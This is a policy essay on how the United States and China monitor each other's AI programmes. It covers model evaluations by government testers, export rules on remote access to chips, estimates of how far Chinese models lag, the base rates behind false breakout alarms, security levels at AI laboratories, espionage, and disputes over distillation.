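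A more ambitious plan came in July 2026 from the AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its scenario, *AI 2040*, has American and Chinese action delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the central bargain as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers", and the plan would still allow a boom in which the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

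The ban is close to the limit that Hendrycks and Khoja chose, except that the two governments would agree to it and check that both complied. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that fear of a common danger does not settle which country stays ahead. The plan gives China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Those terms might persuade Beijing but be unacceptable to Washington, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

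Any such deal would also need a way to deal with cheating. If a few months of secret work could be decisive, the two governments might want a stronger penalty than a return to the race, and Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat of sabotage as a way to enforce agreements that states would otherwise break. Using the threat this way would be somewhat safer than directing it at any project that looked alarming, because the two governments would have written down what they were forbidding and inspectors might be able to show that one of them had done it. Even then, one nuclear power would have to be willing to attack another's laboratories for breaking the agreement.

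## What can each government see of the other's programme, and how wrong can it be?

A government would need to know what a rival's laboratory was doing before sabotaging it or even complaining about it. In late 2026, American and Chinese officials can learn a good deal from the models that companies in the other country release. They can learn much less about those companies' unreleased models, who is using them, and how much of the research AI systems now do on their own.

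### What Washington can see in China

American officials get their best view of Chinese AI from its models. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for testing those models. Donald Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate China's frontier models and assess the state of international competition.

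When the Beijing company Z.ai published its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, where Z.ai could not watch the tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published three weeks later, covers mathematics, science, software engineering and hacking. In one of the software tests, PortBench, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, so developers cannot train their models on the answers.

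Unpublished tests are useful because developers tend to report the results that make their models look best. In April CAISI (2026) examined DeepSeek V4 Pro. In DeepSeek's own results the model matched American models about two months old, while in CAISI's it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent on three sets of competition mathematics, slightly better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but it scored 44 per cent on PortBench, against 60 for Opus 4.6 and 78 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

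Testers see less when they cannot get the weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish its weights only later that month. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested the model within a week. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Moonshot's hosting limited them to a selection of hacking tests. Their overall score for the model's hacking ability is based on one benchmark of 41 tasks, so it is less certain than the scores for other models.

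Even a perfect test of a published model reveals nothing about unreleased models or military use. An army could download the weights and run them on its own isolated computers, and a tester in Washington would have no way of knowing.

American officials can also count chips, using export records for legal sales and satellite photographs of large data centres. But export records do not include smuggled chips, and a count of data centres in China leaves out any chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

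### The rule of 16 November

In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at these rented chips. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that the rule would bring much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

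A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit also applies to companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese, to access through intermediaries, and to companies from Macau and other places under American arms embargoes. Data centres that share workloads count as one.

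The rule restricts access, but it should also produce information. Suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre will not share this, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because Washington thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this licence requirement if they meet monthly reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Separately, Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

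This will give Washington a better but probably incomplete picture of Chinese computing abroad. A Chinese company could rent just under the limit at several unconnected sites, and the people keeping the records earn money from the customers they are checking. If the rule works, it will also give Chinese companies a reason to do more of their training at home on Chinese chips, which American record-keeping does not cover, so a control that slows a rival can also make that rival harder to monitor.

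### What Beijing can see in America

Chinese analysts can read the system cards that American companies publish with new models, which describe the models' abilities and the risks that testers found. They can also follow technical papers, announcements of new data centres and the American press's constant coverage of these companies. Where they can get access, they can question the models directly. But most leading American companies keep their models' weights private, so a Chinese tester has to send questions to the company's servers. The company can record the questions, change the model or cut off the tester.

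Chinese researchers have complained about declining openness. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai on Stanford's 2026 AI Index says major developers keep reducing what they disclose about training data and model size, and cites a transparency index on which the average score fell from 58 to 40. The complaint is about the industry in general, but closed American models are a large part of it.

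The contrast shows in estimates of training compute by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch is confident in its estimate for DeepSeek's R1, about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and considers its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking likely to be right. Its estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and it has none for Google's Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Some Chinese companies are just as closed, and Epoch's estimate for Alibaba's private Qwen3-Max is also speculative.

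The American models that worry Beijing most may be the ones it cannot test. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a post about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds flaws in software and writes programs to exploit them. According to the post, Anthropic gave the model to 13 big American firms in April 2026, and Chinese firms could not get it. OpenAI likewise offers its GPT-6 Cyber model only to selected customers. Keeping such models away from criminals is sensible, but the restrictions leave Chinese officials to judge the threat from the companies' own statements.

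People who change jobs take knowledge with them. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned to China from the United States. But Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research showing that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Pay is one reason, since Chinese laboratories offer roughly an eighth of what American ones do. A returning researcher can explain how a laboratory worked when he left, but that knowledge soon goes out of date.

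Washington therefore learns more than Beijing from published information, but probably less from espionage. The critique of MAIM in AI Frontiers calls security at American laboratories "shockingly lax" and predicts that Chinese ones would be much harder to infiltrate. Beijing may know a good deal about American systems that is not in their system cards.

### What each government can see at home

The US government can see some of its own companies' work quite well. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that are not available to the public. These had some safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

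Intelligence analysts have had a harder time. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* described the onerous procedures analysts had to complete before contacting American companies directly, because their agencies treated such contact as intelligence collection. An analyst who cannot ask an American engineer whether a Chinese technique is new will struggle to judge whether China is ahead.

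Chinese law gives Beijing more power to demand answers, but officials still have to know what to ask. DeepSeek, for example, belonged to a hedge fund and looked to some outsiders like a side project. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the domestic frontier, so officials also have more companies to follow.

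A government that knows too little about its own companies could give a false answer in good faith. If Beijing asked whether an American company was letting AI systems design their successors, Washington might say no because the company had not told it. Beijing might later find out and conclude that Washington had lied.

### How far behind is China?

Some Americans judge how cautious their country can be by the size of its lead. In an essay that Qian quotes, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. On that view, an official who thinks the lead is eight months when it is three could agree to a much too long pause. One who underestimates the lead could reject a pause that would still leave the United States well ahead.

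Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also compared open-weight models with closed ones and found an average gap of four months since January 2026. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 performed similarly to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. In hacking, it performed similarly to Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

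The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that UK AISI put open models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, using a cyber version of Epoch's index.

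The two latest figures came out within a week of each other and are far apart. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind.

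| Source | Date | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | models to December 2025 | index of many tests, Chinese against American models | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| CAISI | 1 May 2026 | nine tests in five fields, some unpublished, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | 29 May 2026 | index of many tests, open-weight against closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | 8 July 2026 | similar tests on GLM-5.2, matched to an American model | about 6 months; about 4 in hacking |
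| UK AISI, reported by The Decoder | before late July 2026 | cyber tasks, open-weight against closed models | 4–7 months |
| Barry | after GLM-5.3's release in August 2026 | Epoch's cyber index, open-weight against closed models | 6–7 months |
| Ahmed | 27 November 2026 | news analysis of where the gap may go | up to 9 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | days until an open-weight model matched an earlier frontier score | 93 days |

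### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates do not all compare the same things. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but Raschka's chart also includes one from Amazon, and companies such as Alibaba keep some of their best models closed. The gap between open and closed models is therefore only a proxy for the gap between China and the United States.

The choice of tests makes a large difference, as the DeepSeek V4 results show. CAISI treats models like students in an exam and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

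1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a certain task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. On an easy task, all three would nearly always succeed and their success rates would barely differ, which is roughly what happened with the competition mathematics.

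Percentages can mislead for the same reason. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported in April that the Stanford index put the performance gap at 2.7 per cent. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent and called this the lowest on record. A government can't work out from a percentage how many months the follower needs to close the gap, so a gap of 3 per cent may not be as negligible as it sounds.

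Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differed most over Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks in its headline, and quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that the model had overturned the belief in a gap of six to eight months. But in the British and American hacking tests, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps of a 32-step attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models did so six and seven times.

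Later tests of other models showed a smaller gap. In November the evaluation company Vals found that a DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent of its objectives in simulated break-ins, against 81 per cent for a restricted OpenAI model, according to a WIRED report relayed by Mediafax. In the harder of the two scenarios, the DeepSeek model achieved 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model achieved 27. Each DeepSeek attempt cost $2 or $3, and each OpenAI attempt cost between $17 and $46, so an attacker could make many more attempts with the DeepSeek model for the same money, which may make up for its lower score.

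Estimates of the gap also depend on when they are made. A Chinese release shrinks the gap immediately, and each American release then widens it again, so an estimate made on the day of a big Chinese release will usually be lower than one made two months later. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, placed Kimi K3 third in the world in July. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

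Even converting points to months can give two different answers. Epoch AI's four-month gap between open and closed models corresponded to 8 points on its index. According to Epoch, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Both figures can be right because the frontier rises in jumps. If a big jump happened four months ago, the follower can be four months behind even though the frontier would take about seven months to rise that far at its average rate.

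I would not put much weight on any single estimate of the lag. In most measurements from 2026, released Chinese models are between three and eight months behind American ones. None of these measurements covers unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller, depending on whether an American or a Chinese company has a much better model in private.

Better measurements may also not calm Washington as much as hoped. When Qian asked people there how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Many accepted that China was behind on the tests but feared it had some advantage the tests could not measure.

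### The DeepSeek surprise

Much of that fear goes back to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The company claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models, on several tests, and that its models had cost far less to develop than American ones. The release shook financial markets, and senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

People often call this an intelligence failure, and it was one at least in its effect, since the officials who needed a useful warning apparently did not get one. But what the agencies knew is still mostly secret. The Cipher Brief mentions reports that some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. It infers from the officials' surprise that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research. That is plausible, but it is also possible that someone wrote a warning and no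 senior official read it.

Plenty of information about DeepSeek was public. Chinese newspapers had profiled the company since 2023 and described its plan to build AI with general human abilities. The research company SemiAnalysis had published several pieces about it. DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year to help them buy computing power. DeepSeek had released V3, the model before R1, in December.

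All of this looks more telling in hindsight. The Cipher Brief also lists DeepSeek's 1,950-square-metre office among the signs that it was a serious company, but many companies that never surprised anyone must have had large offices too. An agency that raised an alarm over each of them would have been wrong nearly every time.

R1 was also less of a leap than it seemed that week. It scored 139 on Epoch's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024 (137) and o1 (143). It was a strong model from a company that most American officials had not been watching.

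The surprise may have made people quicker to believe the next one, much as happened at the start of the missile gap. In July 2026 Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had "reset the AI race overnight". The hacking test results came out a week later and were much less dramatic.

### Arnold's four problems

In his AI Frontiers critique, Arnold uses DeepSeek to argue that neither country can watch the other well enough for MAIM to be safe. He sees four problems.

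The things a state can count are poor guides to progress. Chips, compute and data centres are fairly easy to track, but better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much. According to Epoch's figures, xAI's Grok 3 used nearly ninety times as much training compute as DeepSeek's R1, released a month earlier, and got almost the same score.

Hardware counts still have some value, because a better algorithm also helps whoever has more chips to run it on. Qian argues that the supply of advanced chips and memory is still China's main constraint. A government can use a chip count to estimate roughly how far a rival could get, but not its current progress. Arnold proposes tracking more things, including talent, energy and research methods.

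He also worries that, if progress comes in sudden spurts, a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before a rival understood what was happening. This is not a serious problem for released models, since CAISI published its findings on Kimi K3 after one week and on GLM-5.2 after three. The longer delay comes before release, when outsiders have nothing to test. Even the months or years that Hendrycks and Khoja expect a takeoff to last would help only if somebody noticed it at the start.

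Dispersed development makes monitoring harder. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories building frontier models, some spread over several sites, and says the MAIM proposal leaves this problem to AI-assisted verification tools that do not exist yet. For now, a government can start with the few companies that can afford the largest projects, but it would miss a small company with a very good idea, which is how many people saw DeepSeek in 2024.

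Spying can also start a conflict. A spy who learns how far a laboratory has got will often learn how it got there, and the victim cannot tell whether the spy came to monitor or to steal. Both governments therefore have good reason to prefer sources that do not expose secrets, such as tests of released models and counts made from satellite images.

Arnold adds that a state might spread false information to make its AI look weaker than it is and so avoid sabotage. So far the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai have done the opposite. Both published test results that made their models look better than CAISI found them to be, presumably to attract customers.

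### Why automated research is harder to see than a data centre

A company building a large data centre has to buy land, connect it to the power grid and install cooling equipment. The work takes many months, and hundreds of people can see it from the road. Automating research is harder to see because a company can do it inside an existing building.

A company with 100,000 chips at one site might use a tenth of them in March to run AI systems that design and test new models. By June it might use half, taking the extra chips from other work. The site may draw about the same power as before, and only people with access to the company's systems could see the change.

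Changes in how companies train models have made this worse. Analysts used to look for one enormous run of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Qian reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would fall from 67 per cent in early 2024 to 7 per cent by late 2026, while the share for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, would rise from 5 to 55 per cent. From outside, reinforcement learning probably looks much like a model working for customers or doing research.

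There would be some clues. The company might ration its customers' access because it needed the chips itself, or stop hiring junior engineers. Its staff might talk, and its next model might be surprisingly good. But a chip shortage or a tight budget could also explain the rationing and the halt in hiring, and the better model would arrive only after the research was done.

### How many alarms would be true?

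A government that relies on such clues will get false alarms, probably more than it expects. Suppose an intelligence agency picks out 1,000 suspicious periods, such as months when a rival's laboratory is unusually quiet. In 5 per cent of them, the rival is attempting a breakout, a secret move to get ahead before anyone can respond. The agency raises the alarm in 80 per cent of the real cases and 10 per cent of the innocent ones.

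There are 50 real breakouts, and the alarm catches 40. There are also 950 innocent periods, and the alarm goes off in 95 of those. That makes 135 alarms, of which 40 are true:

40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 0.30

Only about 30 per cent of the alarms are true, even though the alarm seems quite reliable. Innocent periods are so much more common than breakouts that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones.

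| What changes | Share of alarms that are true | Share of breakouts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 20% |
| The alarm catches 95% of breakouts | 33% | 5% |
| The false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 2% | 68% | 20% |
| Two independent alarms must both go off | 77% | 36% |
| Only 1% of suspicious periods are breakouts | 7% | 20% |
| 20% of suspicious periods are breakouts | 67% | 20% |

A more sensitive alarm barely raises the share of alarms that are true. Checking for innocent explanations, such as a laboratory going quiet because it lost its lease, helps far more. A second source also helps if it is independent. If a satellite analyst and a spy both became suspicious because of the same rumour, their agreement adds little. The KGB officers who counted lit windows had much the same problem.

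The last two rows may be the most worrying, because nobody knows the right starting figure. The 5 per cent is a guess, since no country is yet known to have attempted a breakout in AI. An official who trusts the rival might start at 1 per cent, and one who does not might start at 20. If both then saw the same alarm and did the sum correctly, the first would put the chance of a breakout at 7 per cent and the second at 67 per cent.

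Whether to act also depends on what each mistake would cost. Let F be the cost of attacking an innocent project and M the cost of letting a real breakout succeed, and assume that an attack always works. If p is the chance that the alarm is true, attacking has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

With the original alarm, this holds if M is more than about 2.4 times F. A government could therefore attack even if it believed the alarm was probably false. If it thought a miss was a hundred times worse than a false alarm, it would attack whenever the chance of a breakout was above about 1 per cent. That chance is still 10 in 865, or about 1.2 per cent, when the alarm stays silent, so the government would attack whether or not the alarm sounded. Better visibility could restrain it only if the sensors became good enough that silence meant the chance of a breakout was below about 1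 per cent.

A government that describes a rival's success as the end of everything risks attacking on a false alarm. Arnold gives the example of China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and the United States mistaking this for a bid for superintelligence. American sabotage could then bring retaliation, and between two nuclear powers that might do as much harm as the breakout the sabotage was meant to prevent. If these two harms, F and M, are equal, a government should attack only when the alarm is more likely to be true than false. The original alarm had a 30 per cent chance of being true, so it would not justify an attack.

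Asking the other government a question does much less harm than attacking it, so much weaker evidence is enough to justify asking. The answer may also reveal an innocent explanation. But it is useful only if the other government knows what its companies are doing and can prove it.

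## Does weak security at AI companies help or harm stability?

A government that does not trust what its rival says about its AI programme can try to spy on it. If Chinese spies could see inside OpenAI's network, they could find out whether AI systems there had begun designing their successors, and Beijing might worry less about a secret breakout. But the same network holds the model weights and the company's research methods. A spy who can check how good a model is can often copy it too, so weak security at a company may reassure a rival government but also give it the technology.

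### What the atomic spies did

The Soviet Union learned about the American atomic bomb through spies. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, told Moscow both that the bomb was coming and how it worked. When Harry Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Joseph Stalin in July 1945, Stalin already knew about it. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that the spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two. They might have saved it more time if it had not been short of uranium. Someone who stole model weights today would similarly still need chips.

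Knowing about the American bomb project gave Soviet leaders a reason to start their own rather than reassuring them, and Stalin turned it into a crash programme after Hiroshima. The spying also led Washington to misjudge Soviet progress, because the Americans did not know what had been stolen. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

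After Fuchs confessed in January 1950, some American officials made the opposite mistake and overestimated Soviet progress. Fuchs had attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb in 1946, and in February 1950 General Herbert Loper of the Pentagon warned that the Soviets might already be producing hydrogen bombs. They did not test a thermonuclear device until August 1953.

Satellites later let Washington count Soviet launchers without adding to its own arsenal. There is no equally good way to observe an AI programme, because the files that would reveal the most about a model are also the ones most worth stealing.

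### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five levels of protection by the attackers each should stop. The definitions draw on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers with no particular target |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
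| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which run only a handful |

At SL5, a company would keep its weights on computers with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers, and even authorised staff could not carry large amounts of data out of the room. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. The experts agreed about the lower levels but not the top two. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a great power.

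By May 2026, frontier laboratories and government partners had helped write a first draft of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). The draft describes some of its requirements as significant departures from current practice, so few companies are likely to meet the standard soon.

Companies do not publish their security levels. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and model weights hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. If this one expert's guess is about right, leading state hackers could get into most of these companies.

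There is less public evidence about Chinese companies' security. The authorities reportedly made DeepSeek's researchers hand in their passports, which may stop them from taking secrets abroad but does nothing against hackers. Companies that publish their weights have fewer secrets to protect, but they still have unreleased models and research methods.

Research methods are harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's security levels to the techniques and know-how that make models better. A company can keep weights on a few guarded machines, but its methods are also in documents, conversations and people's heads, and an employee may accidentally reveal one at a conference. At the highest levels, a company would have to divide its researchers into separate groups and restrict their travel.

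Stolen methods can greatly reduce the computing power a laboratory needs. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a laboratory whose methods were a year behind its rival's would need about 2.8 times as many chips for the same result.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent, a ratio of about five to one. If Chinese methods were also a year behind, the effective ratio would be about 15 to one. If China then stole the American methods, the ratio would return to about five to one, because China would still have fewer chips.

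### Have the laboratories already lost their secrets?

In April 2025 the American company Gladstone AI reported that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory. According to The Washington Times (2025), Gladstone based this on interviews with laboratory researchers and executives, intelligence officers, hackers, lawyers and others. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) repeats a joke from Gladstone's report, in which researchers at one American company called their employer "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did. Insiders reportedly believed that foreign states regularly stole frontier weights.

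These people may know things they cannot publish, and Mahmood cites reports that companies discouraged security staff from telling outsiders about serious weaknesses. The lack of a public case is therefore not strong evidence that the weights are safe, though a joke and a widely held suspicion are not strong evidence of theft either. "Penetrated" could mean anything from one compromised email account to a complete copy of the best model, and these would have very different effects on the balance between the two countries.

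In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets from Google in 2022 and 2023. He had boasted of his experience with Google's computing platform and proposed to copy and improve it for China. The case shows that an insider could take valuable documents for months, but it did not involve theft of a frontier model's weights.

Mahmood, who writes for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, also treats the large number of Chinese nationals at American laboratories as a sign of a tremendous insider threat. Chinese law requires citizens to assist state intelligence, and Chinese agents pressure researchers abroad. This gives Beijing a way to recruit spies, but it does not show how many of these researchers have spied. Most of the Chinese-origin researchers whom Qian cited had stayed in America.

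RAND found one clear case, Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and arguably a second, in which someone leaked one of the most capable models of its time. These leaks put the weights on the internet, so everyone could see that they had happened, but a spy agency that stole a model would try to keep the theft secret.

The distillation dispute is indirect evidence against the strongest claims. A Chinese company that already had the weights of Anthropic's model Claude would have little reason to send Claude millions of questions through false accounts. Chinese intelligence could have stolen weights and not shared them with Chinese companies, but in that case the theft has done little to improve China's commercial models.

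### The distillation dispute

A developer can distil a stronger model without a break-in, by asking that model many questions and training its own model on the answers. Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones. American companies object when competitors distil American models secretly, against the terms of use.

OpenAI complained to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House had made a similar accusation against China. In June, Anthropic wrote to two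 senators about people linked to Alibaba, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop it, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes a joint advisory from September, in which three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of siphoning capabilities from American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing.

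| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts |
| 10 June | Anthropic | people linked to Alibaba | over 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, almost 25,000 accounts |
| 8 September | FBI, NSA and CISA | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | billions of tokens (pieces of text) since late 2024 |
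| September | Anthropic | Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others | nearly 200 million exchanges |

The last figure comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which carried a Reuters report.

Anthropic can see who uses its models, so it is well placed to notice a campaign, but outsiders cannot check its records. The traffic may also look ordinary: the exchanges in the June accusation average about 26 a day per account, which a busy programmer might reach. Anthropic attributed one campaign to Moonshot partly because details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, which is more persuasive than the volume of traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse and would benefit from restrictions on them.

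China rejects the accusations. In July its commerce ministry said they lacked a factual or legal basis, called them "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. The ministry also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates*, which gives no names or figures. Moonshot attributed Kimi K3's improvement to original changes to the model's architecture.

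After the September advisory, the Chinese embassy in Washington described the American complaints as a deliberate attack on the progress of China's AI industry. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited that progress to self-reliance and called for more cooperation between the two countries, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*.

The copying seems to have made the companies doing it more visible. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An American company could infer from this which skills a Chinese competitor was working on and roughly when, which is more than CAISI can learn before a release.

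### How much can distillation transfer?

The American agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' development. Mahmood argues that Chinese models have stayed a steady few months behind American ones because each new American model gives Chinese developers something to copy. That is possible, but a steady lag could also result from a constant shortage of chips or the time it takes to reproduce public ideas.

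The number of exchanges measures how much text a company collected, not how much its model improved. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they impose new restrictions. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* notes that nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own ingenuity. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had obtained servers with advanced Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand. If so, the hardware may explain part of the improvement he attributed to copying.

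Distillation probably helps most in the later stages of training. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking it would soon affect post-training, while a shortage of computing power would do more harm to the pre-training of new flagship models. In leaked remarks to investors, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000.

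Z.ai missed its November 2026 release date for GLM-5.5 after American companies improved their safeguards against distillation. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the safeguards were part of the reason. This suggests that distillation was useful to Z.ai, but the company still released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model. The new American rule on overseas chips took effect at about the same time, so later delays will be harder to interpret.

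Better protection for weights would not stop distillation. A company could reach SL5 and still sell answers to customers worldwide, and a competitor could train a model on those answers. To prevent that, the company would have to vet its customers much more closely or keep its best models off the market. Either step would also reduce what honest foreign testers could see.

### What leaks do to the race

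Some Americans hope to use their country's lead to slow down and make AI safer. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and stops for six months of safety work. If its model weights are secure, it ends the pause two months ahead. If China steals the best model on the first day of the pause, it can spend the six months improving that model and end up in front. An American government that expects such a theft has little reason to pause.

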